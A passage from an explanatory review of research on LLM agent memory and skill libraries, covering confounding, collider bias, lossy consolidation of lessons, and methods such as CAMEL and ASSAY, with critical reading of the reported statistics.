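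Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much, if at all. The single instruction worked better on average, but it altered two things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The experiment was also an easy test of both changes, because none of its failures meant anything. In practice, some failures mean that a tool has broken, and a model that has just read that nothing may need to change could overlook them. Beck and Forstmeier described this trade-off between false and missed connections.

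In each session of the experiment, a model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it. Real agents retrieve lessons from large libraries and act on them repeatedly, which could make the harm larger or smaller. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model that did badly may have written poor lessons, read them poorly, or both. The worlds were artificial, and the study did not estimate how often real agents face such choices.

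### When a useless rule goes with easy tasks

An agent that never trusts a single run can still go wrong by counting many. Suppose an agent has a rule that does nothing at all. Whether or not it uses the rule, it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It uses the rule on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. After 100 tasks of each kind, its record looks like this:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
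|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 successes in 80 (90%) | 18 successes in 20 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 successes in 20 (30%) | 24 successes in 80 (30%) |
| All tasks | 78 successes in 100 (78%) | 42 successes in 100 (42%) |

The rows above the bottom one show no effect from the rule. In the bottom row, the success rate is 36 points higher with the rule because the agent used it mostly on easy tasks, which were going to succeed anyway. Difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both whether the agent uses the rule and whether it succeeds.

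Differences in task difficulty can also hide a rule's benefit. Suppose another rule raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on both easy and hard tasks. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, the agent uses it on 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones. With the rule, it succeeds on all 20 easy tasks and 32 of the 80 hard ones, or 52% overall. Without the rule, it succeeds on 72 of 80 easy tasks and 6 of 20 hard ones, or 78% overall. An engineer who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the rule does harm and delete it.

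Agents may fall into the first pattern because their libraries of rules come largely from tasks that went well, which will often be the easier ones. The harness then retrieves these rules for similar new tasks, which are probably easier too.

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) found the pattern in real agents. The study gave 17 models short programming and mathematics tasks and ran each task twice, once with a searchable library of skills and once without it. On one set of 80 programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on those where it did not. But on the tasks where it retrieved one, it scored 15.6 points lower than it did on the same tasks without the library. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher in the first comparison and 9.1 points lower in the second. Gemini showed the same reversal on two more sets of tasks.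 The error was in the opposite direction on a different benchmark, where Qwen3-235B scored 7.0 points lower on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the others, although it scored 15.5 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved one than it did on the same tasks without the library.

Running the same task with and without skills removes the difference in difficulty, but another bias can remain. Zhang (2026) illustrates it in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* with a coin-flip example, in which every task is the same, the agent succeeds half of the time, and skills have no effect. If the agent retrieves a skill only in runs that are going to succeed, all the runs with a retrieved skill succeed, compared with half of the separate runs without the library. The skills then appear to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. If the agent retrieves a skill only in runs that are going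 to fail, the skills appear to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points. Some of the losses that Cho and Park measured could therefore come from agents that searched for skills when they were already in trouble. Cho and Park gave both runs of a task the same random seed, which might reduce this bias, but Zhang points out that nobody knows by how much. Cho and Park present their figure as a result of their particular procedure rather than a pure causal effect.

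An agent's memory can also seem to cause failures that are due to the difficulty of the task. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied 16 household tasks on which an agent using Reflexion had become stuck. Repetitive reflections went along with slow progress, which made them look like the cause. They then reran the tasks, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent, built on the old model GPT-3.5, still failed to solve 14 of the tasks within ten attempts, so those tasks were too hard for it. It solved the other two on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its memory.

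The surest way to separate a rule's effect from that of the tasks it is used on is to choose at random when the agent sees the rule. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) applies this method to the memories of agents that answer questions about long conversations. Most of the memories shown to the agent are chosen by the usual search, but a few are chosen at random, so memories that the search never finds can also be tested. On two benchmarks, the search alone never found 54% and 67% of the memories needed for the answers, and any method that scores memories by their results would have rated these worthless. Adding random selection made estimates of each memory's value better at distinguishing the needed memories from the rest, raising their score from 0.54 to a still modest 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimates also failed to predict which memories would help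 with new questions, so a memory's average value in the past was a poor guide to whether to keep it.

### Common causes and selected records

Things other than difficulty can also link a useless cue to success. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes three patterns in agents' memories, with examples from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household tasks such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a countertop.

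An agent can mistake a coincidence for a cause when something recorded in its memory, such as the type of task, affects both what it does and whether it succeeds. On tasks that involve cooling something, agents tend to go to the fridge first, and they also tend to succeed. Visiting the fridge first therefore has a correlation of 0.62 with success, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Controlling for task type reduced the correlation to 0.03. The memory contained the information needed for this adjustment, but a search for similar notes doesn't make it, so an agent might conclude that going to the fridge first is a good way to start any task.

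In the second pattern, the memory omits a common cause. Well-tuned agents explore a room in a spiral, and they also succeed more often because they are better at everything else, but the memory does not record how good each agent is. Spiral exploration is a fair predictor of success in such records, but adopting it will not turn a poor agent into a good one.

The third pattern comes from selecting records by something that has several causes. Suppose the bookkeeping agent checks half of its bank files for errors, at random, and half of the files are messy. An import succeeds if the file is clean or the agent has checked it. The harness stores successful imports and discards the failures:

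| | Agent checked the file | Agent did not check it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 25 successes, stored | 25 successes, stored |
| Messy file | 25 successes, stored | 25 failures, discarded |

The agent checked files at random, but the stored records leave out the 25 failures that would have shown this. In the records that remain, the agent checked every messy file but only half of the clean ones, which makes it appear to have known which files needed checking. A lesson such as "check a file only if it looks messy" would therefore be based on a judgment the agent never made, and an agent that followed it would skip checks it needed.

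When two or more causes share an effect, selecting cases by that effect can create a false link between the causes. Statisticians call the shared effect a collider and the false link collider bias. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of physics, explains that survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that survived, is one form of collider bias. Voyager's library selected its records in this way, keeping only programs that a model had judged successful. In ALFWorld, the harness can also select records when it retrieves them. If it prefers runs of fewer than eight steps, it favors runs in which the agent worked efficiently and runs in which the tomato happened to be close by. Among the short runs, the place where the agent picked up the tomato then seems to matter.

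### What memory adds, and how CAMEL corrects it

To measure the effect of these patterns, the researchers searched recorded trajectories from four benchmarks for pairs of factors that occurred together although neither caused the other. They confirmed each pair with statistical tests and by editing or replaying runs with one factor held fixed. They found 21,972 pairs, including 3,359 for ALFWorld. They then put misleading records of these pairs into agents' memories and asked questions that tempted the agents to rely on them, such as whether an agent should keep exploring in a spiral.

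They also proposed a correction called CAMEL, which changes how a memory system stores and ranks its notes. These are the ALFWorld results for the model Qwen3.6-27B with A-Mem, a memory system that retrieves notes by the similarity of their embeddings:

| | No memory | A-Mem | A-Mem with CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | 51.9% | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| Reliance on cues with a recorded common cause | 10.6% | 39.5% | 20.5% |
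| Reliance on cues with an unrecorded common cause | 7.3% | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliance on cues created by selection | 15.8% | 33.2% | 14.8% |

Memory made the agent much better at its tasks but also much more likely to follow a false cue. Both changes have the same source, because a search that is good at finding relevant notes is equally good at finding misleading ones that look relevant. However, the researchers placed the misleading records in the memory themselves, and the agent without memory never saw them. The results therefore show how readily an agent believes what it retrieves, but not how often its own notes would mislead it this badly in ordinary use.

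CAMEL works on the notes' embeddings and makes three changes:

1. When the agent writes a note, CAMEL subtracts from its embedding the average embedding of the notes already written in the same step. A step is a stretch of the task during which the setting stays the same, such as the time the agent spends at one countertop.
2. CAMEL stores a note whenever it differs from those already in memory, whether or not the task succeeded. This prevents the bias that comes from keeping only successes.
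3. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL takes the notes that the search returned and puts them in a new order, with those that depend least on their setting first.

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for the setting and the second for what the note is about, and the agent writes three notes at the countertop: (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 6). CAMEL stores the first unchanged because there is no average yet. It subtracts (5, 1) from the second, which leaves (0, 2). The average of the first two is (5, 2), so the third becomes (0, 4). The 5 that came from the countertop is gone from the second and third notes, so a later search will no longer match them to a task merely because it also takes place at a countertop. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and each number mixes setting and content.

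For the new order, CAMEL looks for directions among the embeddings along which notes from different steps differ far more than notes from the same step. It treats these directions as traces of the setting. Each note m then gets a score:

σ(m) = median over ℓ of |⟨v_ℓ, h̃ₘ⟩|

Here h̃ₘ is the note's embedding after the subtraction, v_ℓ is one of the setting directions, and the angle brackets measure how far the embedding extends along v_ℓ. CAMEL ranks the notes from lowest score to highest. It drops none of them and ignores their similarity to the task within the shortlist. This needs no further calls to the language model and adds well under a millisecond per note or search.

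In the table, CAMEL undid about two thirds of the increase in reliance on cues with a recorded common cause, and all of the increase for cues created by selection. It undid only about a third of the increase for cues with an unrecorded common cause, which the agent still followed in 42.5% of cases. In a separate test with another model, switching off the subtraction mainly increased reliance on cues with recorded causes, while switching off the reordering mainly affected cues with unrecorded ones.

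CAMEL helps less when a memory holds only a few notes, because averages over so few are unreliable. It also does worse when a harness logs several settings as one step, and when a hidden cause leaves many faint traces instead of one clear one. In online shopping, for example, a seller's marketing budget affects the wording of a product description in dozens of small ways.

The method also never tests whether an action caused a result. It assumes that what the notes from one step share is background and that what distinguishes them is worth keeping. Both assumptions could fail for the bookkeeping agent. If the date conversion in Leeds is superstitious, the note about it still describes a specific action, so the subtraction would leave that part in place. If the conversion is necessary, it is because the bank writes the month first, which is true of every note from that import. CAMEL could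 then remove from the embedding the detail that distinguishes Leeds from Chicago, and make the agent more likely to retrieve the rule where it does harm.

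## How summarizing experience removes a rule's conditions

An agent can turn correct lessons into a wrong rule by summarizing them together. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has two correct notes. One is about the wholesaler in Leeds: "The bank writes the month first and the ledger expects the day first, so swap day and month before import." The other is about a hotel in York: "The American card processor writes the month first, so swap day and month before import." To save space, the agent merges them into "Swap day and month before import." The notes give the same instruction for different reasons, so a summary of only what they share keeps the instruction and loses both reasons. The merged rule also looks better supported than either note, because it comes from two clients.

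In what researchers call consolidation, an agent rewrites several trajectories or notes into a shorter, more general one. It has to decide which episodes belong together and which of their details matter, and it can get either decision wrong.

### Overgeneral rules in Soar

The problem is older than language models. Soar, a problem-solving program of the 1980s, stored what it learned as rules called chunks, which *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes as acquired "from goal-based experience". When Soar could not determine its next step, it set itself a subgoal, solved it, and saved the solution as a chunk. The chunk's conditions were only those features of the original situation that Soar had examined while working on the subgoal, so a solution found in one position of a puzzle could also apply to positions that differed only in irrelevant ways.

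In 1986 the same three researchers analyzed why some chunks came out too general. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) summarizes the analysis with the example of finding the highest number in a set. Soar compares each number with the highest so far and stops when none are left. Suppose the set is 4, 9 and 7. The answer is 9 because 9 is higher than 4 and 7 and because there is no fourth number. Soar examined the three numbers, so the comparisons become conditions of the chunk. The absence of a fourth number does not become a condition, because Soar detected only that it had nothing left to do. The chunk would therefore also give 9 as the highest of 4, 9, 7 and 12.

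To include the missing condition, Soar would have had to determine why none of its other rules applied. Steier and colleagues call this computationally intractable, and add that using the resulting chunk could be slower than solving the problem again. Soar's designers therefore accepted some overgeneral chunks, and in 1987 were still investigating ways to recover from them. *On Masking Effect* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1993) later proposed filters that flag when a retrieved learned rule doesn't suit the situation.

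Soar chose conditions by a fixed procedure, so its designers could say exactly where it would fail. A language model that writes a lesson in prose has no such procedure, so its omissions are harder to predict.

### Rewriting a memory again and again

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model keeps consolidating its experience. Many of their experiments used puzzles that each show ten pairs of colored grids. The model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The six families of puzzles differ in which objects the program must pick out, such as the largest object or the objects inside a frame. The researchers gave the model a correct solution to every puzzle to learn from, so incorrect solutions could not explain any harm from consolidation.

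The test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without a memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and then attempted the same puzzles again. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it solved 18. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved 10.

The paper reports this result inconsistently. According to its abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the introduction gives a failure rate of 46%, and the results section gives 54% as the share the model still solved. The 54% is the success rate, since the model solved 10 of 19 puzzles, or 53%.

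After ten passes, the memory held a single entry, a procedure for treating the largest object as a frame, deleting the frame and everything outside it, and hollowing out whatever was inside. The procedure works for one kind of puzzle, but the entry left out when to use it. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that only required deleting every object of one color. With the memory, the model followed the entry and failed all ten tests, but without it, the model passed all ten with an eight-line program.

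Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 19 puzzles ten times. The model solved 70.0% on average after consolidating in one pass and 55.8% after updating puzzle by puzzle. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a third as large as in the original run. The fall from 100% also overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. The comparison between the two ways of updating avoids this problem because both used the same puzzles.

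They also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without memory:

| | Average success rate | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average barely moved in the first round because large gains on some puzzles nearly offset large losses on others. GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles after that round, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Without memory, it had solved each of those 11 at least half the time, so it can't have averaged more than 63% on the other 22. One round of consolidation thus made most of the puzzles easier for the model but left it unable to solve a third of them. Rules that suit some puzzles but get applied to all of them would produce this pattern.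 After ten rounds, the model's success rate on the 20 puzzles it could still solve was about 64%, so most of the benefit had disappeared too.

In another experiment, four other models had full control over their memories and could inspect, revise or delete any entry. The researchers tested each one on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best result along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
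| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, although GPT-5.5 improved by only one puzzle. According to the paper's caption, every model ended at or below its level without memory, but Sonnet 5 ended above it. The best of several measurements also tends to be a lucky one, so some decline from it would appear even if the memory stayed equally good. Between the first and last results, two models declined, one stayed level and one improved. Continual updating therefore did not reliably improve results, but it did not always leave a model worse off than having no memory.

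Longer prompts don't explain the losses. Padding prompts with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points.

### How the wording changes

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the lessons themselves. One lesson, from a text simulation of school science experiments called ScienceWorld, was that an agent may need "a lighter, fire source, or oven" whenever a task involves turning a substance from one state into another. A lighter won't help with freezing, which is also a change of state.

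Another memory from ScienceWorld contains narrower lessons, which recommend a lighter or an oven if the stove is broken. The researchers did not trace the broad rule to lessons like these, but removing the condition that the stove is broken would produce a very similar rule. In this second memory, the condition was present after the first round of consolidation, missing after the tenth and present again after the twentieth. The agent's average test scores at those points were 7.45, −7.68 and −8.66, so the score did not recover when the condition returned.

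ExpeL, which distills trajectories into general insights, has records that show how one rule lost its conditions. Each rule has votes, which increase when the model endorses or edits it. This rule began as a procedure for household tasks that involve examining one object with another, such as a book with a lamp, and had 28 votes. By round 80 it had 46 votes, and the rule was to take the simplest action that advances the current subgoal. By round 200 it had 99 votes, and the rule was to prioritize actions "that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway. The rule kept its earlier votes when it was edited, so it appeared better supported even though it had become less useful.

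A rule can also become advice for every task while staying quite specific. In one memory for the same household simulation, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light up target objects with the desk lamp, but only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a lamp.

To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update. It learned from one puzzle at a time and then attempted puzzles it had not seen:

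| What happened at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, and saw the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, and did not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| It wrote no lessons and kept the solutions as code | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The results don't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs, and hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20 points. The model seems to have distorted each new lesson to resemble the ones it had already written. This harm may depend on very frequent updates, since hiding the earlier lessons didn't help when the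 model learned from eight puzzles at a time.

Even the best set of lessons did worse than the stored code. The researchers attribute this to details lost the first time the model summarizes a solution. However, solutions stored as ordinary prose scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best lessons, so the gap may come at least partly from the difference between code and prose.

### Keeping the episodes instead

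If consolidation loses information, an agent might do better by skipping it and reading its past episodes directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the household simulation, comparing stored episodes with three systems that write general lessons: ACE, which maintains a list of short lessons, Agent Workflow Memory, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting one document. These are the average success rates over four repetitions:

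| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All episodes | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| 16 episodes | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

Both models did better with all the episodes than with any set of lessons, and 16 episodes were enough to match or beat ACE. But a model had already condensed each trajectory into a description, a cleaned-up record of the actions and some guidelines. The comparison is therefore evidence against merging episodes, but it doesn't show whether shortening a single one does harm. A summary of one import in Leeds can still include the bank and the ledger, because the agent has no second client whose details conflict with them.

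When the researchers let agents keep, delete or consolidate episodes, the agents mostly kept them. Agents that could not consolidate episodes did at least as well.

Treating stored lessons as tentative also helped. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt of a model whose memory had deteriorated. The resulting instruction was to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to study the examples first. This raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3% without any change to the memory.

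### Conditions lost from business procedures

Unlike in puzzles and simulated kitchens, the conditions on a rule in office work often come from laws and company policies. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 240 business tasks in 24 groups. In each group, an agent studies five training tasks and writes a skill, and a fresh agent uses the skill on five new tasks that combine the same business's rules in different ways. In two of the four groups that the researchers examined closely, the skills made agents perform worse.

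In one of these groups, the agent finishes a court's paperwork after hearings. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored 48.4% on the new tasks without a skill, but only 39.8% with a skill it had written from the training tasks and their correct answers. In writing the skill, the model had turned incidental details of the training cases into general rules. Several training answers did not include certain fees, so the skill listed them as fees never to charge. Some dates were roughly 30 days apart, so 30 days became the default deadline. The correct fees and deadlines depend on conditions such as the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the case, which the skill often left out.

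One of the new tasks included a case that the court had postponed without a final order. Treating that case as finished would make the outcome, charges and document all wrong. The agent scored 17.8% on this task with the skill and 40.0% without it.

The agent scored 73.9% on the training tasks with the same skill. A skill that has lost its conditions can still work well on the tasks it came from, because those tasks met the conditions. The replay tests described in a later section must therefore include tasks that don't meet them.

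The other group involved medical decisions. In a training task, a patient had a potassium level of 3.2 and no symptoms of an irregular heartbeat, so the hospital's protocol called for potassium by mouth and a follow-up at 08:00. In a new task, the level was 2.8 and the patient had symptoms, so the protocol required urgent escalation and a follow-up at 18:00. An agent that reused 08:00 would repeat the training answer without the conditions that made it correct. GLM-5.2 scored 64.3% on this group without a skill and 58.9% with one. The agent could read the protocol during each task, so the skill had little to add and could lead the agent to rely on worse information.

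Zhou and colleagues suggest that each rule in a skill should record three things. For the Leeds rule, they might be:

| What to record | Entry for the Leeds rule |
|---|---|
| The evidence that triggers the rule | The bank file has the month first and the ledger expects the day first |
| The parts of the output that it changes | The date column |
| The conditions under which it stops applying | The bank and the ledger use the same order, or the ledger can read both |

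With these entries, an agent would have a reason to leave the Chicago dates unchanged. But the suggestion comes from four hand-picked cases that used different models, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it improves skills. It also would not correct a superstitious rule, because an agent that wrongly believes the conversion made the Leeds import work could fill in every entry and still hold that belief.

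### Why agents still need summaries

An agent can't keep every episode, because its records will eventually outgrow what the model can read at once. Even short lessons can exceed that limit. When GPT-5.4 could not see its earlier lessons to avoid repeating them, it accumulated almost five times as many entries as when it could, and they eventually overran its context window.

Leaving out details also makes a lesson useful for new tasks. In the eight-puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a small board to put them in order. Steier and colleagues calculated that Soar would need 230 rules to store a complete set of solution steps if each rule applied to only one step. Soar needed only 61, because its chunks ignored tiles that were not yet in place and worked equally well on rotated or mirrored positions. The same mechanism dropped only irrelevant details in the eight-puzzle, but in the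 highest-number problem it dropped something that mattered, which made Soar's chunks too general.

Summaries by language models can also be very useful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 household trajectories into a memory of ten lessons in a single pass. With this memory, the small model Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. The much weaker GPT-5 nano then rewrote the memory 200 times, using a few more trajectories each time, and Qwen's score fell to 22. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated rewriting from the effect of using a weaker writer.

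Fewer, larger updates did less damage in the puzzle experiments. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every puzzle, its accuracy after 400 updates was 43.2%, compared with 59.0% when it consolidated 32 puzzles at a time. A model is more likely to identify which examples belong together when it has more of them in view. Lessons also beat stored episodes in a few cases. On tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74% of the time with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with any selection of episodes. Qwen3.5-27B reached 76% with lessons that ACE wrote from correct solutions and 73% with its best selection of episodes. Both differences are only a few tasks out of 100.

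In GDPevo, skills written from worked examples raised each of the four agents' average scores by 5.2 to 16.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 improved in 23 of the 24 groups. But the benchmark's design guarantees some of this benefit, because the researchers aimed to keep only groups in which a test agent had improved after studying the training tasks.

The largest gain among the four cases that Zhou and colleagues examined came from a skill that kept its conditions. The skill raised GPT-5.5's score on engineering project management tasks from 51.2% to 80.2%. In one new task, nine pieces of work were unfinished before a product release. Four had serious blockers or incomplete critical dependencies, while the other five needed only monitoring, and the skill distinguished between the two groups. A cruder rule, such as "Do not release while work is unfinished", would also have correctly delayed the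 release, but it would have treated all nine items as reasons to wait. The skill also included directions on where to look, and the average number of tool calls per task fell from about 30 to 16.

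## Why a rule that helps on one task harms another

Whether a rule helps depends on the task, the other rules in the library and the model using the rule, and a single average score can hide these differences. For example, a skill library that lets an agent solve 10 more tasks out of 100 raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but so does one that lets it solve 30 new tasks and makes it fail 20 it used to solve. *The Regression Tax* (2026), which compares agents with and without skills across 5,832 runs, therefore counts newly solved tasks separately from newly failed ones.

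In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 answered 124 mathematics questions with and without a skill. The skill raised its score by 6.60 points on 53 questions and lowered it by 4.93 points on the other 71. The gains and losses each total about 350 points, so the overall effect was 0.00. However, the researchers divided the questions into these two groups after the evaluation, which makes opposite effects easier to find.

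*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) separately refined a PDF-handling skill for two professional roles. The two versions improved performance in their own roles by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but each reduced performance in the other role.

### Measuring each skill on each task

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, propose a method called ASSAY that looks for such effects one skill at a time. It starts from an existing library, such as the 103 skills that GPT-5.1 had gathered on AppWorld, the simulation of phone apps. The researchers add five templates written by hand, including one for reading every page of a long list. ASSAY then hides random parts of the library:

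1. It takes 15 development tasks, which are separate from both the tasks that produced the skills and the final test.
2. It draws 12 random selections of skills, called masks. Each skill has a 40% chance of being in each mask.
3. The agent attempts every task once with each mask, which makes 180 runs.
4. For each skill j and task i, ASSAY computes a difference in means:

C[j,i] = (success rate on task i with skill j) − (success rate on task i without skill j)

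Chance decides when a skill is present, so the agent cannot favor it on easy tasks. To see how the scores can cancel, suppose the bookkeeping agent's date rule is in 4 of 12 masks, and an engineer checks each result against the correct books:

| Task | With the rule | Without the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import the Leeds file | 4 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 1.00 − 0.25 = +0.75 |
| Import the Chicago file | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.00 − 0.75 = −0.75 |
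| Chase an unpaid invoice | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.00 |

The scores in the row have a range of 1.50 (the highest minus the lowest), but they average zero, which makes the rule look useless. The agent needs the rule to succeed in Leeds, but would ruin the Chicago ledger if it applied the rule everywhere.

ASSAY uses the average and the range to rebuild the library in three steps. It first considers splitting up to 15 skills that have a range of at least 0.40. A language model rewrites each as two skills with opposite conditions. For example, an instruction to go through every page of results became one skill for doing so when browsing and comparing products, and another for not doing so when buying a specific known item. ASSAY keeps a split only if the agent does at least as well on the development tasks as before.

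After splitting skills, ASSAY retires those whose average is within 0.10 of zero, then merges near-duplicates. Splitting has to come first because ASSAY would otherwise retire skills like the date rule. Because of the limit of 15, splitting first protects only some of these skills.

The last stage, per-task masking, happens when a new task t arrives. ASSAY finds the 8 development tasks with the most similar descriptions and predicts each skill's effect as a weighted average of its scores on them:

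Ĉ(j,t) = Σᵢ wᵢ C[j,i]

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar tasks. If the prediction is below −0.10, ASSAY hides the skill from the agent for this task. Suppose a Boston client sends a file, and the task description resembles the Chicago one. The weights are 0.6 for Chicago, 0.3 for Leeds and 0.1 for the invoice. The date rule's predicted effect is 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.225, so ASSAY hides it. But per-task masking can only act on conditions that appear in the task description. If the description doesn't mention where the bank is, Leeds and Chicago may get equal weights, in which case the prediction is zero and the agent still sees the rule.

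### What ASSAY improved

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of AppWorld tasks and on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated retail customers. The table gives success rates in percent for the agent without skills and then with ASSAY's library:

| Model | AppWorld, standard (168 tasks) | AppWorld, harder (417 tasks) | τ-bench (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8 → 71.4 | 30.2 → 41.0 | 60.3 → 62.6 |
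| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 → 75.6 | 50.4 → 64.0 | 68.0 → 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9 → 77.4 | 52.5 → 66.4 | 62.6 → 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1 → 88.7 | 81.1 → 85.4 | 73.9 → 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1 → 83.3 | 47.0 → 69.3 | 63.9 → 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 → 89.3 | 70.3 → 75.3 | 73.0 → 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 → 81.0 | 49.4 → 54.9 | 65.2 → 73.9 |

Before ASSAY changed it, the skill library that ACE built for GPT-5.1 lowered the success rate on the harder AppWorld tasks from 52.5% to 49.9%. In one task, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that fit a small countertop. It failed without skills because it ignored the size limit, and it failed again with the full library. It succeeded after ASSAY hid two irrelevant skills, one of them about checking playback on Spotify.

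Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of the method mattered by adding the parts one at a time for GPT-5.1 on the standard tasks. The templates raised the success rate from 61.9% to 67.9%, rebuilding the library raised it to 69.9%, and per-task masking raised it to 77.4%. They conclude that choosing the right skills for each task matters more than removing bad skills from the library. Masking did add the most, but its 7.5 points amount to about 13 tasks, and the researchers report this breakdown for only one model. Five templates that people wrote without using any measurements added almost as much, 6 points. ASSAY's lead over ACE includes the effect of these templates, so it does not come only from better selection.

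Two models gained nothing on τ-bench. The paper attributes this mainly to their already being good at the tasks, but GPT-5.4 started 11 points above GPT-5.1 and still gained 7.

### Do most skills both help and harm?

In the paper, over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills have a range above 0.40, but chance alone would produce ranges that wide. The ranges therefore don't support the paper's claim that nearly every skill "helps on some tasks and hurts on others".

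Each score compares about 5 runs with the skill to about 7 without it. A run either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation of a score can be as large as

√(¼ × (1/5 + 1/7)) ≈ 0.29

The range is then the difference between the luckiest and unluckiest of 15 such scores. For 15 independent draws from a normal distribution, the range averages about 3.5 standard deviations, which here is about 1.0. A skill with no effect could therefore easily have a range more than twice the threshold. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add no noise, but even if only seven of the 15 tasks varied, the average range would be about 0.8. According to the paper's appendix, roughly 100% of skills with no effect would pass the threshold.

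The differences in the individual examples could also be due to chance. One skill tells the agent to check that names match its contacts before requesting money. Its average score was −0.03, with +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks involving a single app. The highest and lowest of 15 purely random scores would average about +0.5 and −0.5. It is sensible to explain the difference by saying that the check catches ambiguous names in the first case and wastes effort in the second, but one can usually think of a reason after seeing the numbers.

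Wang and colleagues acknowledge that single scores are too noisy to test, and offer six other checks instead:

| Check | Result | Would noise also produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASSAY hides different skills on different tasks | 96% of hidden skills are hidden on only some tasks | Yes, because random scores also vary by task |
| Hidden skills score lower than visible ones | Gap of 0.147 | Yes, because ASSAY hides skills for having low scores |
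| Some skills have a positive average but a negative prediction for a task | Examples found | Yes |
| The two versions of a split skill score differently | 7 of 13 pairs differ by at least 0.05 | Yes, because the noise in a skill's average can reach 0.075 |
| Scores keep their sign when the 12 masks are resampled | 70–71% of the time | Yes, about 75% of the time |
| Hiding the best-scoring skills hurts performance | Loss of 4.7 points | Unlikely |

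The paper compares the fifth result with a chance level of 50%, which is too low. Resampling draws from the same 12 masks, so a score that was high by luck stays high in most of the new samples. A score that is pure normally distributed noise keeps its sign three times out of four.

Only the last check clearly tests the scores against new results, and it suggests that they contain information about which skills are good. However, a skill that helped equally on every task would also score well, and hiding it would also hurt performance, so the check does not show that skills help on some tasks and harm others. The 7.5-point gain from per-task masking is better evidence of that, but settling the question would require comparing per-task masking with hiding the same few low-scoring skills on every task.

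The validation therefore does not answer the objection, and the 90% figure remains unsupported. By the paper's calculation, using 50 masks instead of 12 would raise the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 on one task from 38.5% to 98%. This would take 750 runs instead of 180.

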